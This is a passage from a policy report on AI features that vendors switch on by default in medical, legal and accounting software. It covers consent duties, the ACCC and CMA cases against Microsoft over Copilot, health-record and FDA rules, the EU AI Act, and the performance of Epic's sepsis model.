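*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), a reply in the same journal, accepts the right but rejects this defence of it. If the right depends on the patient's concerns being rational, somebody has to judge each patient's ideology or religion. The reply bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead. It would also limit the right where a refusal would harm the patient needlessly, cost too much or deprive other patients of care.

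That seems the better foundation. Competent adults can already refuse an operation for a bad reason or no reason, and it would be odd to make them pass a test before refusing software. The limits matter more in practice, because an exception for refusals that cost too much could eliminate the right once AI is part of the platform. A doctor who can switch off suggested diagnoses for one visit can honour a refusal at almost no cost. If the vendor offers no switch, the doctor would have to change to a different health record system, so the vendor's design determines whether the patient can refuse.

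A right to care without AI also depends on doctors still being able to provide that care well. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, defend a right to a second opinion, which is easier to honour because the opinion needn't come from a physician. Holm (2024) argues that patients should at minimum have a right to know that AI was involved and how, and says they may also need a right to "human only" care. A 2025 commentary led by Ploug, described in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, calls for rights to an explanation, to a second opinion, and to give or withdraw consent.

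When AI is on by default, the right to know matters most, because a patient can't ask for a second opinion on an AI suggestion if neither they nor the doctor knew it came from AI.

### What lawyers must ask their clients

American lawyers have more specific instructions. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. Under that opinion, whether a lawyer needs a client's consent depends on what the tool does with the information entered into it.

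The opinion's main concern is self-learning tools, which improve by learning from what people enter and could reveal one client's secrets in an answer to somebody else. Even when only one firm uses the tool, a colleague on an unrelated matter might see something they shouldn't. A lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before entering any information about the case. The Bar Examiner explains that a lawyer who uses the same tool only to generate ideas, without entering client information, doesn't need consent.

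Many firms would like to get the client's consent in the engagement letter, the contract a client signs at the start. Opinion 512 rules out doing this with a general clause. The client must be told why the lawyer wants to use the tool, what kinds of information will go into it, how others could use that information against the client, and what the benefit is. A sentence saying that the firm "may use AI tools" explains none of this, and it can't explain a feature released after the client signed.

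Some uses of AI call for disclosure but not consent. According to 2Civility, the website of an Illinois commission on lawyers' professionalism, lawyers may have to tell clients about AI when it affects whether a fee is reasonable or informs an important decision in the case.

Mondaq's *ABA weighs in on generative AI use in legal practice* notes that the opinion is persuasive but not binding. The committee expected that new technology might change its conclusions. Several state bars have since issued their own opinions, which mostly apply existing duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision to AI, according to the National Law Review.

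Opinion 512 assumes a lawyer who decides to type something into a tool. AI inside a document system works differently, because the client's files are already there and the software can read them without anyone typing. The sensible reading is that the lawyer's duty depends on whether the information reaches a system that learns from it, regardless of who put it there. On that reading:

- HeinOnline's summaries of journal articles need no consent, because they contain nothing about a client.
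- A question to a research assistant such as CoCounsel or Protégé might need consent if it gives away the client's problem and the vendor trains on questions.
- AI in a document system raises the most serious problem, because it may read every client's files, including those of clients who would have said no.

A firm can find out whether a vendor trains on its data only by checking its contract or asking the vendor. This is why Internet & Technology Law recommends that vendors get separate permission for switching a feature on and for training on customers' data. With a single switch, a firm that wanted the summaries couldn't refuse the training.

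### What accountants must ask their clients

On paper, tax clients have the strongest right to say no. Section 7216 of the US tax code makes it a crime for a tax return preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's tax return information, or use it for anything other than preparing returns, unless the client consents or an exception applies. The penalty is up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine for each violation. Section 6713 adds a civil penalty of $250 per disclosure, up to $10,000 a year, and does not require intent, according to AI Lab Library's *Quick Reference Card*, part of an unofficial study guide.

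The definitions of disclosure and use are broad. Disclosure means making the information known "to any person in any manner", according to The Tax Adviser's *The many implications of Sec. 7216*. Use means relying on the information to take or permit an action. Morris, Manning & Martin's *When Is Consent Enough* gives the example of analysing a client's data to see whether they can contribute to a retirement account.

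Where the law requires consent, a tax preparer's client must give it in writing before the disclosure. The preparer generally can't refuse to prepare the tax return because the client said no, though TechGuruIT, an IT firm, notes a narrow exception for disclosures to another preparer who is helping with the return. Doctors' patients and lawyers' clients have no such explicit guarantee that they can refuse and still receive the service.

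But accountants can share a great deal without consent. They may pass information to another preparer in the United States for "auxiliary services" connected with preparing a return. According to the Journal of Accountancy, "preparer" here includes anyone who provides those services, so it can include a software company. That lets accountants keep clients' data in an ordinary online tax package without asking each client.

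Whether AI fits the exception depends on what it does and where. The exception doesn't cover services that include substantive decisions about someone's tax. Software that reads a wage form and copies the figures into the right boxes should qualify. An AI reviewer that decides whether a home office is deductible is applying tax law and probably doesn't qualify. AI Lab Library's *The Exceptions Framework (§301.7216-2)* adds that a general-purpose language model isn't clearly a "preparer", which matters if the tax package passes the data to another company's model. Morris, Manning & Martin's *Tax Return Information, Consent, and AI* recommends express written consent before disclosing return information to an AI platform.

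If the exception applies, section 7216 gives clients no right to refuse or even to know; otherwise, they can refuse and still get their return done. Whether it applies may depend on whether a server is in Ohio or Ireland, which the client has no way to find out.

In June 2026, the IRS office that disciplines tax practitioners issued guidance confirming that their existing duties of diligence, competence and confidentiality still apply when they use AI, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. The guidance didn't create new consent rules for AI. Practitioners remain fully responsible for accuracy, confidentiality and the reasonableness of their fees (Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use*), so they can't shift the blame to a software vendor, even for a feature they didn't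 order.

### An update that summarises client files overnight

Suppose a vendor's overnight update adds an AI feature that writes a summary at the top of every client's file. The vendor sent the notice to an administrator who is on holiday, and by morning the AI has processed every file.

It is too late to ask for consent to what happened on Tuesday, but the firm can still ask for consent to any future use. In all three professions, the safest first step is therefore to switch the summaries off, if the software allows it, and then ask the vendor what data the AI read, where it ran, whether another company received the data, and whether anyone kept it or trained on it. The firm should also save a record of the summaries in case somebody has already relied on a wrong one.

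The doctor's case raises the fewest consent problems but the most urgent safety problem. HIPAA lets clinics share records with contractors for the clinics' own operations without asking each patient, as long as the contract has the right protections. The manager needs to check that the contract covers this use. Meanwhile, the doctors should check the charts of any patients they saw on Wednesday morning after reading a summary.

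What a clinic must tell patients about the AI summaries depends on the state. California's AB 3030 doesn't apply, because the summary goes to the doctor. Texas's broad disclosure law probably does apply, but it requires disclosure by the day the service is first provided, which has already passed for patients who are halfway through treatment. Telling those patients at their next visit seems to be the best a clinic can do. If the summaries suggest diagnoses and the doctors use them, the Texas rule on diagnostic AI also applies.

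The lawyer first has to find out whether the tool is self-learning. If it is, the firm needed each client's informed consent before Tuesday night and doesn't have it. The firm should keep the feature off, ask the vendor to delete the data it took, and tell the clients whose information may have reached others. If the tool doesn't learn from the files, and the vendor already held them under a duty of confidentiality, the firm probably doesn't need consent.

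A law firm has to check that AI summaries respect its internal barriers. A summary could carry facts between two lawyers whom the firm keeps apart because their clients are in conflict. Some corporate clients also forbid the use of AI on their files, and the firm may have broken those terms without knowing it.

**The accountant** is subject to section 7216 even if the AI only wrote summaries, because a summary of tax return information is itself tax return information, according to AI Lab Library's *§7216 Decision Framework, What Triggers Consent for AI-Assisted Tax Work*. If the vendor ran the AI in the United States, under contract, and the summaries contain no tax decisions, the exception should cover them. If the data went abroad, the accountant needed written consent beforehand, so a form signed on Thursday would be too late.

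The accountant probably committed no crime on Tuesday, because they didn't know the feature was sending data abroad. Leaving it on after finding out would be a knowing disclosure. The civil penalty applies whether or not the accountant knew. It is $250 per disclosure, so 40 disclosures would reach the yearly limit of $10,000.

All three should also reread what they have told people. If a clinic's leaflet or a firm's website promised "we do not use AI on your records", that became false overnight on Tuesday, when the AI was switched on. The people who relied on the promise deserve a correction even where no law requires one.

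Suppose a client learns that the firm's software writes AI summaries of client files, and asks the firm to leave theirs out. If the software has a setting for individual files, the firm can do this quickly. Otherwise it can turn the summaries off for everyone, or tell the client that the only way to refuse is to go to another firm.

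## How regulators treat AI that is switched on by default

Regulators have powers over AI that is switched on by default, but legislators wrote most of them for other problems. Consumer authorities can act when a company misleads its customers. Competition authorities can act when a company uses its strength in one market to win another, and safety regulators can act when a product could hurt someone. A firm that wants to keep one client's file out of an AI summary, or to use its old software without AI, gets help only if one of these powers happens to cover its case.

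An order to sell a version without AI would again let customers refuse AI when they buy the software. An order to add an off switch would help administrators, or individual professionals if they had access to the switch. Requiring AI to be off by default would protect people who never open the settings, which in a small practice may be everyone.

### The Australian case against Microsoft

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced higher prices. The annual price of a Personal subscription rose by 45 percent, from A$109 to A$159, and the price of a Family subscription by 29 percent, from A$139 to A$179. A year later the country's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft in the Federal Court, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers about their options.

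These subscribers had set their plans to renew automatically. Microsoft told them about the change in a blog post and two emails, which the ACCC says gave the impression that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. But they could also switch to a "Classic" plan, which kept the old features and price without Copilot. To find one, a subscriber had to open the subscriptions section of their Microsoft account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

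The ACCC gives the example of someone who bought a Personal plan in April 2024. In January 2025 Microsoft emailed them to say that AI features were coming and the price would go up. A few days before the renewal date, it sent a second email with the new price and instructions for cancelling. Neither email mentioned the Classic plan, and on 19 April the subscription renewed at A$159.

The regulator alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the plan so that more people would stay on the expensive one. It is asking the court for penalties, injunctions and compensation for subscribers. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the court can't determine the benefit, the limit can be 30 percent of the company's adjusted turnover while the breach lasted.

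Within weeks, Microsoft emailed subscribers to express regret, told them about the plans without AI, and offered refunds to eligible subscribers who switched, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. "In hindsight, we could have been clearer," the company said. iTnews cites an estimate that the refunds could reach A$175 million. That looks high for a single year, because even if all 2.7 million people had Personal plans and switched, a year's price increase would total A$135 million.

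The number of people who took the refund would be a minimum for how many didn't want Copilot at that price, since anyone who ignored the email kept Copilot.

At the end of July 2026, the law firm Slaughter and May still described the Australian case as ongoing, but the suit has already led Microsoft to tell customers about a plan they had struggled to find. The ACCC learned of that plan from consumers' reports and forums such as Reddit, whereas the bookkeepers' complaints on Intuit's forum go only to Intuit.

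### Misleading customers about an option, or not offering it

Even if the ACCC wins its case completely, customers won't gain a right to software without AI. The regulator's complaint is that Microsoft hid the Classic plan. If Microsoft had withdrawn the Classic plans altogether, its emails would have been accurate, but customers would have had less choice. The ACCC warns that the options and prices are "entirely in Microsoft's control" and could change at any time. A cautious vendor could therefore respond to the case either by advertising an AI-free plan or by not offering one.

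The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 29 July 2026. As Slaughter and May explain, Microsoft gave existing British subscribers to the Personal and Family plans Copilot and other new features from January 2025, at no extra cost until their subscription period ended. It then moved them to a more expensive plan unless they switched or cancelled. Annual Personal subscribers paid about £25 a year more on the new plan. Existing customers could move to a Classic plan for a limited time, but Microsoft had stopped selling the original plans to new customers.

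The CMA is examining whether Microsoft's messages before renewal gave people the information they needed, including the £25 difference. The CMA can fine a company up to 10 percent of its global turnover for breaking consumer law. Italy's competition authority is also investigating Microsoft over subscription renewals.

New British rules against "subscription traps" should take effect in spring 2027. They may make it easier to cancel a subscription, but cancelling is only part of the difficulty for a professional whose records are stored in the product.

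These matters concern household plans. The Australian case expressly excludes business subscriptions, but Australia's general ban on misleading conduct in trade isn't limited to household customers. An accounting firm could in principle rely on that ban if a vendor concealed a business subscription without AI. British law on unfair commercial practices protects individuals acting mainly outside their trade or profession, so a solicitor buying software for a practice would need to rely on other law.

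One lesson professionals can still take from the household cases is to ask vendors in writing about a version without AI, because a false answer would be much easier to challenge than silence.

### Strategic market status

The CMA is running a second, larger investigation of Microsoft, which covers business and public-sector customers but not households. On 16 October 2026, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*. The status applies to companies with "substantial and entrenched market power" and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity. It doesn't mean the company has done anything wrong. Microsoft would be the third company to receive the status, after Google and Apple.

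The proposal covers Microsoft's office software, its operating systems for computers and servers, its databases and its security software. The CMA set out its concerns in May, in *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). The CMA estimates that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on these products for work, and it is considering how far to include Copilot.

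Some of the CMA's concerns closely match complaints about default-on AI. One is bundling, including when Microsoft adds new tools to an existing package. The CMA wants customers to be able to choose alternatives "without any commercial penalty". A law firm that has already paid for Copilot Chat as part of its office suite has to pay again if it prefers another company's assistant.

The CMA is also concerned that defaults and design may steer people towards Microsoft's products. It cites settings enabled by default, prompts inside programs, and the number of steps needed to reach an alternative. It also says that features that learn from use can become more valuable the longer people use them. If so, a default could be harder to change after two years than in its first week.

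If the evidence supports it, the CMA could require Microsoft to give customers a meaningful choice between bundled and unbundled products, or to change its setup screens and prompts. The May document doesn't propose requiring an off switch for AI or having AI off by default. Both seem possible under a power to deal with settings that are on by default, but the CMA said at the time that it had formed no view on whether to intervene.

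The CMA has commissioned interviews with British customers about what they buy and whether they could switch, according to its *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). The interviews should help test the critics' claim that professionals can't easily leave an incumbent platform, but they won't show how many customers are stuck.

### How long a remedy would take

Designation would change nothing by itself for a customer who wants to switch off Copilot. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) explains that it would only give the regulator a basis for considering further measures. The process has several stages:

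1. The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to make its final decision, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).
2. If it designates Microsoft, it can impose conduct requirements, which are rules about how the company must behave. For each one it has to identify an aim, then show that the rule would be effective and proportionate.
3. It has to consult the public before imposing the rule.
4. It may decide not to pursue a rule if Microsoft offers voluntary changes that would help customers sooner.

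The CMA may follow up on AI features in office software. Before acting, it plans to investigate further whether customers can freely choose AI tools, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*.

A conduct requirement lets the CMA act to prevent harm without proving that it has already occurred, which is a large advantage over an ordinary competition case. Whether regulators should have this power is disputed. The American think tank ITIF argues in *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that "business software" is too broad a category and that the UK should deal with any concerns through its regular competition law. That would protect Microsoft from rules based on mistaken predictions, but customers would have to wait while the regulator built its case.

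Microsoft told the CMA that it had released more than 1,100 new features in a year across Microsoft 365, Copilot and related products, or about three a day. No regulator could assess each one before release. If the CMA wants to protect customers' ability to refuse AI features, it will need a general rule about how new features are introduced, such as requiring an administrator's approval for any that read client files.

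### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft (2026), responding to the CMA's May document, argues that it faces strong competition in every product under investigation and that AI is making that competition stronger. It says many customers, particularly small ones, sensibly prefer a single package from one supplier, while others combine Microsoft 365 with other companies' products. Ingham reports that after the October proposal, Microsoft said all its products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable".

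Microsoft's submission describes Copilot deployment as "an admin-controlled and optional paid add-on". This is a fair description of the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot, but not of the free Copilot Chat, which most business customers get by default. The CMA should assess customer choice separately for each product, because Microsoft's best evidence concerns the paid product, while the complaints about defaults are mostly about Copilot Chat.

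Microsoft also argues that adding AI to existing products is how software companies compete. It told the regulator that "AI functionality is offered with all modern software across the industry." This is an argument against singling out Microsoft, but it also means that a customer who wants no AI would get another built-in assistant by switching to a competitor.

*Response to the CMA's Invitation to Comment*, from an unnamed large British customer of Microsoft, gives a more mixed account. The customer has about 160,000 users, roughly 13,000 of them knowledge workers. It values how well Microsoft's products work together, and its staff use Copilot heavily once they have it. But it says that leaving would take years, and that retraining people would occupy a sizeable team for many months, not counting the work of moving old files.

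The same organisation finds that buying products separately can cost much more than buying the package, so it buys the package by default. When a department wants to try a competitor's tool, managers compare the tool's full price with a Microsoft function they have already paid for. The organisation expects AI to deepen its dependence on Microsoft, because an assistant becomes more useful as it gains access to more of the organisation's documents and messages.

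This is only one customer, but an organisation with 160,000 users has buying power and specialist staff that a three-lawyer firm lacks, and it still describes the package as hard to refuse. Its complaint differs from the bookkeepers' because its staff want other AI tools as well as Copilot, and it doesn't ask the CMA for software without AI.

### The Teams commitments

European regulators have already made Microsoft sell its office suite without Teams. Slack, a rival messaging service, complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft was tying Teams to its office software, and in 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from Microsoft that are legally binding in the EU.

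According to the CMA's summary of Microsoft's commitments, the company must offer versions of its suites without Teams at suitably lower prices, make competing products work better with its own, and let customers take their data with them when they switch. Microsoft has voluntarily applied the commitments worldwide, but the UK can't enforce them.

The law firm Macfarlanes suggests in *Getting down to business* that the CMA may want something similar for other business software. Google has urged the CMA to treat the Teams case as a precedent for acting promptly, according to EconoTimes.

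The same approach to Copilot Chat would require Microsoft to sell its business suites without the assistant at a lower price. Customers would regain the ability to refuse the assistant at purchase, which they have largely lost. But if the discount were only a few pence, most firms would take the AI whether they wanted it or not, and a competitor selling its own assistant would gain little.

Microsoft could reasonably object that Teams is a separate program, while Copilot works inside Word, Excel and Outlook. A regulator would have to decide where the assistant ends and the word processor begins. Few people would want to buy a version of Word without its spelling checker, and some AI features may come to seem just as ordinary. But Microsoft has already shown that it can partly separate Copilot from its Office programs. It sells households a Classic plan without Copilot, and it removed Copilot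 Chat from the Office programs for users without a Copilot license at its largest customers.

In the Teams case, the remedy took five years to get from Slack's complaint to binding commitments, and by then many organisations had built their working habits around Teams. The unnamed British organisation reports that Teams use is nearly universal in some parts of its business. If regulators ordered Microsoft to unbundle Copilot in 2031, some customers might by then find it hard to work without it.

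European regulators have two other powers they could use faster. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules on defaults and user choice for the largest platforms. Its designation of Microsoft covers Windows but not the office suite, so it doesn't extend to Copilot inside Word. The Act may help explain why Microsoft exempted customers in the European Economic Area from the automatic installation of its Copilot app, but Microsoft gives no reason in its instructions to administrators. Germany's competition authority can also prohibit some of Microsoft's conduct because of the company's importance across markets.

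### A choice of AI is different from a choice of none

Competition authorities want customers to have a choice of suppliers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says its priority is for British customers to benefit as AI becomes part of business software, and to have innovative products from a range of companies. The CMA could achieve this without helping a lawyer who wants no AI used on client files.

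Suppose the CMA required Microsoft to show every customer a screen offering Copilot and two competing assistants. Although this would give the competitors a fair chance, a firm that wanted no assistant would still have to pick one unless the screen included an option to decline all three. That option would be easy to add, but the regulator would have to think of it, and the companies answering its consultations have little reason to suggest it.

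Better connections between products could make refusal harder. A competitor's assistant needs similar access to documents, calendars and email to match Copilot. A rule that opened this access would let a firm replace Copilot with something it trusts more, but it would also give administrators more assistants to keep away from confidential files.

Unbundling helps both firms that prefer a competitor's AI and firms that want no AI at all, because both can buy the same version of Word without Copilot. For people who want to refuse AI, a lower-priced version without it is therefore the most promising of the CMA's possible remedies, even though its purpose would be to help competitors.

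The remedy would apply only to Microsoft. EconoTimes reports that Google supports the proposed designation, but Google's own business subscriptions also include AI. Epic, athenahealth, Intuit and HeinOnline are also outside the investigation.

### What health record vendors must disclose

American rules for health records deal with decision support more directly. ONC, the federal health-technology office, runs a certification programme for record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and many clinicians need certified software to avoid lower Medicare payments, so most of the market takes part.

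Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required certified systems to meet standards for predictive decision support, which is software that learns from data and produces predictions, classifications or recommendations to support a decision. For each model the vendor supplies, users must be able to see 31 pieces of information, which people in the industry compare to a nutrition label or "model card". These include the model's purpose, its training data, uses the developer warns against, and its test results. The vendor must also manage the model's risks and publish a summary of how it does so.

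HTI-1 also requires the system to let designated users select which decision support to activate. Of all the American rules, this comes closest to protecting an administrator's ability to refuse AI. A hospital could read the label on a model that predicts which patients will return, see that the developer never tested it on patients like the hospital's own, and leave it off. But the rule does not require every AI feature in a health record to be off by default.

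This gives hospitals better information about AI that comes with their record system than about AI they buy elsewhere. The record system's vendor has to complete the label for its own models, but for another company's model it generally only has to provide a place for the information. This partly addresses the concern that nobody reviews built-in AI, if someone at the hospital reads the label.

The label is less useful for Alder Street's features. An AI scribe drafts a note, which may not count as supporting a decision under the rule. A chart summary could count if the doctor relies on it to choose a treatment. The fax sorter classifies documents, which is hard to call decision support unless the classification affects how quickly somebody acts on a letter.

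In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove more than half of its certification criteria, along with the model card requirements for AI. The proposal was part of a wider effort to reduce the cost of regulation, and ONC took comments until late February 2026. Vendors must meet the existing requirements until a final rule replaces them.

The cut is reasonable in some respects, because preparing the labels costs money, which burdens smaller vendors most, and a label protects nobody if clinicians never open it. But even if doctors rarely read the labels, a hospital committee can use them to compare models or to justify leaving one off. Without the requirement, a hospital as large as Stanford could still demand the information in its contract, while Alder Street would depend on its vendor choosing to publish it.

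### When the FDA reviews decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. If an AI feature counts as a device, the vendor may have to show the agency that the feature is safe and effective before selling it. Otherwise, the FDA does not review the feature before sale, and the hospital relies on the vendor's testing and its own.

Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device in 2016. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

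- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns from diagnostic instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

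In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on how it applies these conditions. The 2022 guidance treated software as more likely to be a medical device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. Vendors therefore don't have to add pointless alternatives, and more AI can reach doctors without FDA review.

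Under the fourth condition, a doctor's ability to check the software is a reason not to regulate it. That is sensible if doctors actually do the checking that patients' safety depends on, but most of the faulty drafts in Biro's simulation got past them.

The FDA is even less likely to have authority over many default-on features, because Congress also excluded software for clinic administration and, under certain conditions, for keeping electronic patient records. A fax sorter probably falls under the first exclusion. A scribe that only writes up what the doctor and patient said is probably not a device either, but one that suggests a diagnosis has to meet the four conditions to be excluded.

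When software counts as a medical device, the FDA can keep it off the market if it is unsafe, and could in principle require a safe way to stop or override it as a condition of approval. These powers protect patients at every clinic, including patients whose doctors would never have thought to refuse the software. But a doctor or patient may not want a device even if it is safe and effective, and the FDA doesn't decide whether a vendor may include it in the price of a health record system.

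### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use them in a particular situation, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar control. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

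Article 26 puts duties on the organisations that use high-risk AI, which the Act calls deployers. A hospital or firm in this position must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- give oversight to people with the training, competence and authority to do it;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the provider if it may present a serious enough risk;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

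These duties should lead vendors to build off switches. A hospital can't suspend an AI feature it can't turn off, so it would have good reason to reject a product without an off switch, or to demand one before signing. An American clinic using the same product might benefit too, since a vendor that has built the switch for Europe could offer it elsewhere at little cost.

The Act's weakness here is that its high-risk rules probably don't cover most of what vendors switch on for professionals, including meeting notes, document summaries and AI that categorises transactions. High-risk systems include AI that is part of a medical device needing an independent assessment, and AI for a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The list covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that helps a lawyer prepare a case, and it also leaves out bookkeeping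 and tax preparation.

Amendments agreed in 2026 also postponed these duties, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A European hospital whose record system gained an AI diagnostic tool this autumn must wait nearly two years before the Act requires that its doctors be able to stop it, although medical device law already applies. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices out of the part of the Act that imposes these duties directly, so the duties may never apply to such tools in this form.

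A more general duty took effect in February 2025, requiring organisations to make sure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. Later that year the Commission proposed to soften this duty. Training would help a practice manager recognise a new feature and know what to ask the vendor, but it wouldn't make the vendor provide a way to turn the feature off.

People affected by high-risk AI get less protection than the professionals who use it. Deployers that use AI from the list of sensitive uses to make or help make decisions about people must inform those people. This duty doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, and being informed about AI doesn't entitle a patient to a diagnosis without it.

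### What each regime protects

The table leaves out the rules on professional conduct and patient disclosure because they bind the clinic or firm, not the vendor. "Possibly" means the regulator seems to have the power but hasn't used it for this purpose.

| Regime | What it protects | Can it require an off switch? | Can it require a version without AI? | Can it require AI to start switched off? | What it leaves open |
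|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law, as in the Australian, UK and Italian matters | Accurate information about plans and prices | Not its purpose | No, but a vendor mustn't mislead customers about one that exists | Not its purpose | Whether the vendor sells anything without AI; the current cases cover household plans |
| UK strategic market status | Competition in business software | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Whether "choice" includes no AI; every vendor except Microsoft |
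| EU commitments on Teams | Competitors to Teams, and customers who prefer them | No | Only a version without Teams, but a model for Copilot | No | Copilot and other AI |
| US certification of health records | Information about decision support | Partly, since designated users select what to activate | No | Not for AI in general | Scribes, sorters and other AI outside decision support; the future of model cards |
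| FDA device rules | Patients' safety | Possibly, as a condition of approval | No | Possibly, as a condition of approval | Software that isn't a device, and whether a customer wants a safe one |
| EU AI Act | Safety and human oversight of high-risk AI | Close to it, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No | Most everyday AI in legal, accounting and office software |

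## What refusal did for safety, and what could replace it

A hospital that can switch off faulty AI doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act. In the spring of 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts from Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The university paused the alerts in April, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem at other hospitals. The hospitals' daily alerts rose by 43 percent between three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, although they had 35 percent fewer patients.

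### Five things refusal can do

Michigan's pause stopped the alerts at one site. Refusal can do four other things for safety, and default-on AI affects each of them differently.

| What refusal can do | Who has to refuse | Does default-on AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a faulty feature at one site | An administrator, or a professional for their own patients or clients | Only if they have no off switch and can't ignore the feature |
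| Signal to the vendor that something is wrong | A buyer who goes without the AI, or an administrator who switches it off | Partly: bundling removes the lost sale, but vendors can still count switch-offs |
| Keep a comparison group without the AI | Some buyers, administrators or professionals, while others accept | Yes, if everyone gets the feature at once and nobody can turn it off |
| Keep skills and fallback procedures alive | Professionals, and patients or clients who decline | Not if people can still work the old way |
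| Stop one fault reaching everyone at once | Buyers and administrators who wait, or who choose another product | Mostly, unless the vendor releases the feature in stages |

A vendor will notice a lost sale, and it can ask an administrator why they switched a feature off. It learns much less when professionals do not use a feature, because some of them, as at Vanderbilt, are not refusing it.

The comparison group matters because a vendor that switches a feature on for everyone can only compare results from before and after the change. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) explains how this can mislead if results were already improving. Suppose a clinic made 30 errors per 1,000 notes two years ago, 26 last year and 24 this year, after the AI arrived. If the earlier trend had continued, the clinic would have made only 22 this year, so the drop to 24 doesn't show that the AI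 helped.

People who refuse are an imperfect comparison group, since they may differ from those who accept. The AI may also affect them indirectly, a problem that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls contamination. For example, a doctor who never starts the AI scribe still reads the notes it drafted for her colleagues. Comparing whole clinics would avoid much of this contamination.

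Refusal also keeps people in practice. A doctor who types her own notes can carry on when the scribe fails, and a patient who declines a recording gives a doctor who normally uses the scribe a reason to write a note unaided. The Norwegian and Polish studies of endoscopists don't settle how much practice doctors need. Staff may forget a clinic's procedures before they lose their skills. If Alder Street's staff stopped filing faxes by hand, in a year nobody might remember which letters went to which doctor.

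### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model shows how hospitals find out that AI built into their software works less well than the vendor reported. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic reported a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, a standard measure of accuracy on which random guessing would get 0.5.

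In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model's area under the curve, which measures how well it separates patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It alerted staff to almost one in five patients, but only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight people to find one case (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). It also missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

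The figures differed mainly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could get credit for "predicting" sepsis that a doctor was already treating. The researchers excluded scores produced after the clinician had acted.

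Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients. A model that ranks patients poorly can still be useful. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland in which Epic's sepsis warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

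By 2021, about 170 hospitals and other care providers had adopted the model. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the FDA had not reviewed it, and no formal system monitored its performance across sites or required anyone to report problems centrally. A hospital without its own researchers had to wait for someone else to publish. The Michigan data came from patients hospitalized in 2018 and 2019, so other hospitals used the model for more than a year after those stays before they could read the results.

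Later tests elsewhere produced similar results to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and found an average score of 0.65. At nine hospitals in one network, the score ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's models for predicting readmission and the end of life also performed worse than the company had reported, but its model for predicting patient deterioration performed about as well as reported.

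Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which addressed the earlier criticisms and let hospitals tune it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the original at every site. Staff still had many false alarms. When each system set its alerts to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients flagged had sepsis.

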